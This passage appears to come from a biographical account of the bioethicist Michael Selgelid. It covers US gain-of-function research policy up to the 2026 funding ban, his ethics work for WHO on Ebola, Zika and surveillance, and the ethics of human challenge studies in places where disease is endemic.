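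### What NSABB recommended

NSABB completed its recommendations in 2016. According to Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, White House guidance issued in 2017 kept the board's principles largely unchanged. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted them for its own funding decisions on 19 December 2017, which ended the pause. One change that may matter is that the board required that the pathogen could be expected to arise naturally, while the 2017 version required only a "credible" source of a future pandemic, which might include an engineered pathogen.

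| Federal principle, 2017 | Closest principle in Selgelid's framework |
|---|---|
| Independent experts judge the project scientifically sound | Proportionality, in part |
| The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic | Research imperative, in part |
| The potential benefits justify the risks | Proportionality |
| No safer method could answer the same question equally well | Minimisation of risks |
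| The laboratory can work safely and respond to accidents | Minimisation and manageability of risks |
| Researchers will communicate the results responsibly | None |
| The funding allows for continuing oversight | Evidence, in part |
| The project is ethically justifiable | Justice, in part |

The overlap is considerable, but it's weak evidence that Selgelid influenced the board. His review found wide agreement that scientists should minimise risks, and the health department's 2013 rules for H5N1 research had already included that idea. The values listed under the last federal principle include respect for persons, beneficence and justice, which come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement on research ethics.

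Better evidence is that Selgelid briefed the board twice and that its report referred to his paper, as Evans notes, so the board evidently consulted his work. But it also required a project to satisfy all eight of its principles, the kind of framework Selgelid had argued against. The list also omits democracy and international engagement, though these would be odd conditions for a single grant. He probably informed the board's discussion of ethics more than he shaped its rules.

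### Alternative experiments and important questions

Evans thought the federal principle on safer methods was too permissive. It applied only to methods that could answer the same question, and a different experiment nearly always answers a slightly different question, so hardly any project would fail the test.

Evans proposed comparing experiments by their purpose. Gryphon had found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and 3 of 13 in coronavirus research. For the other goals, a safer experiment might do as much good even if it taught scientists something different. Evans accepted that some risky work might pass this comparison. Some MERS studies resumed during the pause because they aimed to develop an animal model of the disease, which other methods might not have achieved.

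He gave an example in which one experiment has a 90% chance of saving 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of killing a billion. A second experiment has the same probabilities but would save 9.9 million people or kill 10 million. The first has a positive expected benefit, so it might pass a test that considered it alone, but the second would save about 9,000 more lives on average, after subtracting expected deaths.

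One objection is that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. Evans replied that funders already decide which questions to pay for, and that society already limits research that endangers others. He recommended that the government fund comparisons of risky experiments with their alternatives. These comparisons would gradually build a kind of case law.

The white paper partly meets Evans's objection. Selgelid's principle of minimisation concerns benefits to public health, so it doesn't allow a risky study merely because its scientific question is unique. But the principle requires a safer alternative to be equally beneficial, and Evans's second experiment is not quite as beneficial as the first. Selgelid's literature review reports a view that would fill this gap, though he didn't include it in the principle. Lipsitch and his co-author Alison Galvani argued that any extra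 risk must bring enough extra benefit to outweigh it.

Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who had served on NSABB for nine years, argued that risk-benefit calculations had failed to produce agreement because nobody can measure the value of research while it is going on, and because estimates of risk depend heavily on assumptions. They would instead let the importance of the scientific question determine how much risk is acceptable. Their approach might allow a gain-of-function experiment, under safe conditions, to find out whether a wild virus can spread among mammals, but it would not allow one that gives HIV new ways to spread.

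This is much the same as Selgelid's research imperative, which he had combined with seven other principles. The other principles are needed because there may be a safer way to answer an important question, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. Imperiale and Casadevall also call for continued discussion and support for bodies like NSABB, but otherwise leave it unclear who should judge a question's importance. Selgelid would give the public a larger role in judging it.

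### From oversight to a funding ban

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a broader policy was due to replace the 2017 rules on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* of 7 May that it would stop accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH went further in June, deciding to end support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it everywhere else until the new policy was in place.

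Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadline had passed without a policy. The government approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research that might fall under the ban must go to a new independent review body. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

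The policy draws the kind of bright line that Selgelid wanted to avoid. The risky flu study in the invented example would probably fall under the ban because it would make a virus more transmissible, even though it would save lives on average. A footnote leaves some room for interpretation by requiring officials to weigh a study's contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Selgelid thought that refusing to fund research was easier to justify than censoring it, because a refusal doesn't directly interfere with anyone's freedom to do science. For the same reason, a refusal offers less protection. The ban doesn't stop privately funded work, and the government says that stopping it would take further legislation.

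It also does not bind other countries. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, had argued for stricter controls and international oversight rather than an outright ban, partly because a domestic ban might give rival countries an advantage.

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, part of the US health department, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, fears that the policy could be either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report. About 40 projects were still on hold, according to the same report, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

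NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged research paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

The 2025 order also called for new rules on buying synthetic genetic material, and NIH issued guidance on them on 13 November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*. By 13 July 2027, federally funded laboratories must buy only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. Miller and Selgelid had proposed a duty on suppliers of this material almost two decades earlier.

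## Advising the World Health Organization on infectious disease

Selgelid's work for the World Health Organization (WHO) is harder to assess than his papers for the Australian and US governments, which set out his own arguments. He did most of his WHO work on panels and in consultations, which usually publish what the group agreed but not who argued for what. However, he told Monash University that he had drafted the ethics section of WHO's guidance on life science research.

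### Two Collaborating Centres

By July 2009, Selgelid headed a WHO Collaborating Centre for Bioethics at ANU. WHO was then forming its bioethics centres into a global network. It lists the network's first meeting as taking place in Santiago, Chile, in April 2009.

Selgelid couldn't take the designation with him to Monash in 2012. According to the Australian Global Health Alliance, it belongs to a particular department or centre, regardless of who directs it. Institutions can't nominate themselves, but WHO may propose a designation after at least two years of successful joint work. The host usually pays for the work that follows.

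Monash announced its own designation in August 2014, two and a half years after Selgelid became director. By then it was the only WHO bioethics centre in Australia, so ANU's designation must have ended. According to Monash University's *Monash becomes WHO Collaborating Centre for Bioethics*, the centre would raise awareness of ethics in health, help build expertise and give technical assistance to WHO's member states. It would also work with WHO on the ethics of infectious disease control and biomedical research, both subjects Selgelid worked on.

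A designation typically lasts four years. Monash Bioethics Centre's *Ethics for Real-World Solutions* gives 2022 as the end of the current one, which would fit two full terms. Jamrozik had succeeded Selgelid as director by then, since WHO (2022) names him in that role in its report on the network's work from 2019 to 2021. A brochure from WHO (2023) still lists Monash, under Jamrozik, among 14 centres.

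Monash's designation may have lapsed since then. WHO (2026) counted 12 centres in March 2026, and IBME, the network's Zurich member, counted 11 the following month, but neither named them all. The Australian Global Health Alliance's list of Australian centres includes no bioethics centre, but the list is undated and may be incomplete.

### Ebola, Zika and public health surveillance

Selgelid was also a member of an ethics panel that WHO convened in August 2014 on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Some patients had received drugs never tested in humans. WHO asked whether using untested drugs was permissible in such an emergency and, if so, under what conditions.

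The panel agreed unanimously that using unproven treatments was permissible if patients gave informed consent and the likely benefits outweighed the risks. WHO's summary of the meeting also called for freedom of choice, confidentiality and community involvement. The panel concluded that anyone using such treatments should also study them scientifically. Otherwise, doctors might treat hundreds of people without learning whether a drug had helped or harmed them.

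This raised the question of how to run the studies. In a placebo-controlled trial, some patients with a very deadly disease would get no experimental drug. Selgelid mentioned the problem in his 2016 interview with Monash but didn't give his own answer. WHO kept developing its guidance on unproven treatments and published a new version in April 2022, after COVID-19 had made the question urgent again.

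Zika raised different questions, because infection during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. In 2016 Selgelid took part in a consultation in Washington held by the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. He reported a strong consensus there, which he evidently shared, that women should be able to make their own informed decisions about their pregnancies.

He then joined WHO's Emergency Committee on Zika, which considered whether to recommend postponing, cancelling or moving that year's Olympic Games in Brazil. In June the committee judged that the Games carried a very low risk of spreading the virus further between countries, and the Games went ahead in August. Selgelid described the question in the interview but gave no view of his own.

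Selgelid concluded from these episodes that WHO needed ethics guidance for outbreaks in general. WHO had been writing its guidance one disease at a time, with separate documents for influenza and tuberculosis, but Ebola showed that health workers and officials also needed something to consult when an unfamiliar disease appeared. Selgelid's centre hosted a meeting on this in November 2015 at Monash's site in Prato, Italy, and WHO published the general guidance in 2016.

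A year later WHO released the first comprehensive international guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance, the collection and analysis of health data to detect outbreaks or track the spread of disease. The network of Collaborating Centres developed them while Selgelid chaired it, according to Monash University's *Monash plays key role in development of first international guidelines* (2017). Under the 17 guidelines, countries have a duty to collect good data and use it for legitimate purposes, and other countries should help those that can't afford to. Individuals should cooperate, but they are entitled to data security and protection from stigma.

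Selgelid himself commented on consent, noting that researchers normally have to ask people before studying them, whereas health authorities often gather similar data without asking. He thought surveillance was ethically important because disease control depends on it, and that this made safeguards for individuals important too. As chair, he presumably helped steer the project, but the network had 10 member centres in September 2017 (WHO, 2025), so the guidelines can't be read as a statement of his personal views.

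### Liberty, poverty and security

Quarantine can confine a few people for weeks, a heavier burden than the small loss of privacy that surveillance imposes on most people. Selgelid's moderate pluralism allows quarantine only when the danger is serious and no milder measure would work as well.

Even when a quarantine is justified, society must decide what it owes the people it confines. In *Pandethics*, Selgelid discussed quarantine and isolation, the duty of health workers to treat patients, and the allocation of scarce resources in a flu pandemic. A nurse who treats infectious patients and a traveller in quarantine both bear a burden for other people's benefit. In 2007 Selgelid, with T. Ly and Ian Kerridge, called for a fair system of compensation for people under public health controls. Compensation may also make the controls work better, since a labourer who would lose a week's pay has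 a good reason to hide a fever.

Selgelid criticizes bioethics for neglecting the diseases of poor people mainly on grounds of justice, but his work on drug resistance also appeals to everyone's self-interest. In a 2007 article, *Ethics and Drug Resistance*, he traced much of the problem to the way societies distribute medicines. Wealthy people often take antibiotics they don't need, while poor people often can't get a full course. Both help resistant microbes survive, which can then infect other people.

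A patient deciding whether to finish a course of tablets has little reason to consider the harm that drug resistance could do to strangers. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and markets tend to handle them badly. Selgelid concluded that drug resistance gives governments an additional reason to treat health care differently from ordinary goods. By this reasoning, a rich country that pays for tuberculosis treatment abroad is partly protecting its own citizens.

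Governments sometimes take the appeal to self-interest further and call a disease a threat to national security. This can bring money and political attention that doctors have failed to get by talking about suffering. Selgelid and Christian Enemark, a scholar of international security, examined this approach in a 2008 article on HIV/AIDS, *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*. They warned that governments should use it sparingly because it may lead them to suspend ordinary rights. They also thought the word "security" would lose its force if used too loosely.

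AIDS is a difficult case for this argument. It has killed tens of millions of people, and in the worst-affected countries it has weakened armies and public services. But it spreads slowly, mostly through private behaviour. Emergency powers would do little to stop it and might deter people from getting tested. The money that comes with the security label could save many lives, though, so the label may be worth accepting where courts and the press can limit emergency powers. Selgelid and Enemark later edited a book on these questions, *Ethics and Security Aspects of Infectious Disease Control* (2012).

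### Human challenge studies where disease is common

In human challenge studies, scientists deliberately infect volunteers, so most of these studies need fewer than 100 people. An ordinary vaccine trial may need tens of thousands, because researchers must wait for some participants to catch the disease in daily life. Of the more than 40,000 people who had joined challenge studies since the Second World War, only about 400 had done so in low- and middle-income countries by 2018, even though these countries suffer most from infectious disease.

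Jamrozik and Selgelid argued that scientists should run more human challenge studies, which deliberately infect participants, in places where the disease is common. In a companion paper in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings* (2020), they set out where experts agreed and disagreed. Both papers drew on published work and on interviews with 45 people, including 33 scientists and 7 ethicists. All 45 accepted deliberate infection under some conditions. Many of the scientists had worked on challenge studies themselves, which makes this agreement less significant.

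The case for local studies is partly scientific. In cholera studies, some North American volunteers had more than 13 litres of diarrhoea, while volunteers in similar studies in Thailand had at most about 3.6 litres, perhaps partly because earlier infections had left them with some immunity. A vaccine might also work differently in the two groups, and the people who need it live in places with cholera.

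There are also ethical reasons to recruit local volunteers. Partial immunity may make a study safer for them, and people who might catch the disease anyway take on less additional risk. For example, if someone has a 40% chance of catching a disease this year, deliberate infection raises that chance by 60 percentage points, compared with almost 100 for a volunteer in a country without the disease. Local volunteers may also gain useful immunity or get a vaccine that turns out to work. Still, Jamrozik and Selgelid accept that most challenge studies probably increase a volunteer's overall risk.

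Local conditions can also add dangers. Scientists running a malaria study in Nairobi kept the volunteers on site because heavy traffic might have delayed treatment for anyone who fell ill at home. Jamrozik and Selgelid think such precautions are worth the extra money, since volunteers in poorer countries shouldn't face greater risks than volunteers elsewhere.

#### Consent and payment

Consent standards have changed a great deal. *History of Human Challenge Studies*, a chapter in Jamrozik and Selgelid's 2021 book on the subject, describes a malaria study in East Africa whose 1954 report mentions 30 volunteers but no consent process. Researchers now often hold several information sessions and then test whether volunteers have understood.

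Jamrozik and Selgelid doubt that preferring university students as volunteers is a good general rule, though some scientists do so because they expect students to understand the study better. Students may feel pressure from their own teachers to join, and they are often richer and more urban than the people a vaccine is for. Social scientists who worked alongside some studies found that many less educated volunteers could give adequate consent after careful explanation. People who have seen malaria in their own families may also understand what they're agreeing to better than most students do.

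Payment varies widely. Volunteers who stayed on site received up to about $500 in Kenya and about $300 or more in Thailand, while volunteers in Colombia received only their expenses. Critics worry that large payments might tempt poor people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, or to hide an illness that would exclude them. Most interviewees still thought payment should reflect the burden of taking part, though they didn't agree on how to set the amount. Many saw a double standard in accepting high payments in rich countries but not in poor ones.

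#### Risk to other people

Volunteers might infect people who never agreed to take part. Scientists have reduced this risk by running malaria studies in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease, and by keeping volunteers on site in studies of diarrhoeal disease. But volunteers normally have the right to leave a study at any time, and Jamrozik and Selgelid treat the problem of volunteers who leave while infectious as unresolved.

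The interviewees also disagreed about how much one extra infection matters where thousands of people already catch the disease. An African scientist thought most such risks were more academic than real. A European scientist called each case "a drop in the ocean that can result in death". Jamrozik and Selgelid think scientists should reduce the risk as far as they can and ask the community what it is willing to accept. They also think a study in a poorer country needs local support as well as approval from an ethics committee.

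#### The objection from injustice

The argument from existing risk has a troubling precedent. From the 1950s, doctors at the Willowbrook institution in New York infected children with hepatitis, partly on the grounds that they would probably catch it there anyway. But the children faced that risk because the institution was overcrowded. People in poor countries often face a high risk of disease for similarly unjust reasons, such as bad housing and weak health systems. It seems wrong for scientists to treat an injustice as a reason to expose its victims to more danger. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might prefer to expose richer volunteers to a larger risk instead.

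Jamrozik and Selgelid reply that well-run studies add little risk, and that a study that added a lot of risk would be wrong even if the same study would have added more risk elsewhere. They also argue that keeping poor people out of research to protect them can deprive them of its benefits. If scientists test vaccines only on healthy Europeans, they may continue to neglect diseases that Europeans rarely get.

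This is a good reply if the people who bear the risk eventually get the vaccine. But Jamrozik and Selgelid doubt that every study should have to deliver a tangible benefit, since that would rule out early research that a later vaccine may depend on. They would judge the research programme as a whole, provided there is reasonable confidence that it will continue. That is sensible for planning research, but if the funding runs out after the first study, its volunteers will have taken the risk without getting a vaccine.

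*Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*, a 2026 study of Vietnamese students' views, takes its definition of human challenge studies from Jamrozik's work. It also reports continuing concern that limited clinical facilities could make these studies more dangerous in poorer countries.

### The COVID-19 debate

The companion paper appeared in May 2020, while scientists were debating whether to infect volunteers with the new coronavirus. Jamrozik and Selgelid noted that much of their analysis also applied to COVID-19, since people everywhere now faced some risk of catching it. In a separate article for *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, they argued that studies infecting volunteers with the virus could be acceptable if they were likely to speed up or improve vaccine development, kept risks low and had public support.

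COVID-19 was a harder case than malaria, because doctors had no cure and knew little about its lasting effects. Jamrozik and Selgelid didn't think uncertainty alone ruled out a study. Scientists could choose volunteers at low risk of severe illness and watch them closely. But results from healthy young adults might reveal little about how well a vaccine would protect older people, who were in the most danger.

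WHO published eight criteria for COVID-19 challenge studies that same month. Jamrozik helped develop them, and Selgelid co-authored the version in the journal *Vaccine*. Conventional trials produced the first vaccines in late 2020, before British scientists infected their first volunteers in March 2021. The strongest argument for challenge studies in 2020 was that they would bring a vaccine sooner. They came too late to do that for the first vaccines, but they could still help scientists understand the infection and compare later vaccines.

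Selgelid's latest known statement on infectious disease is his 2025 encyclopedia chapter with Jamrozik.
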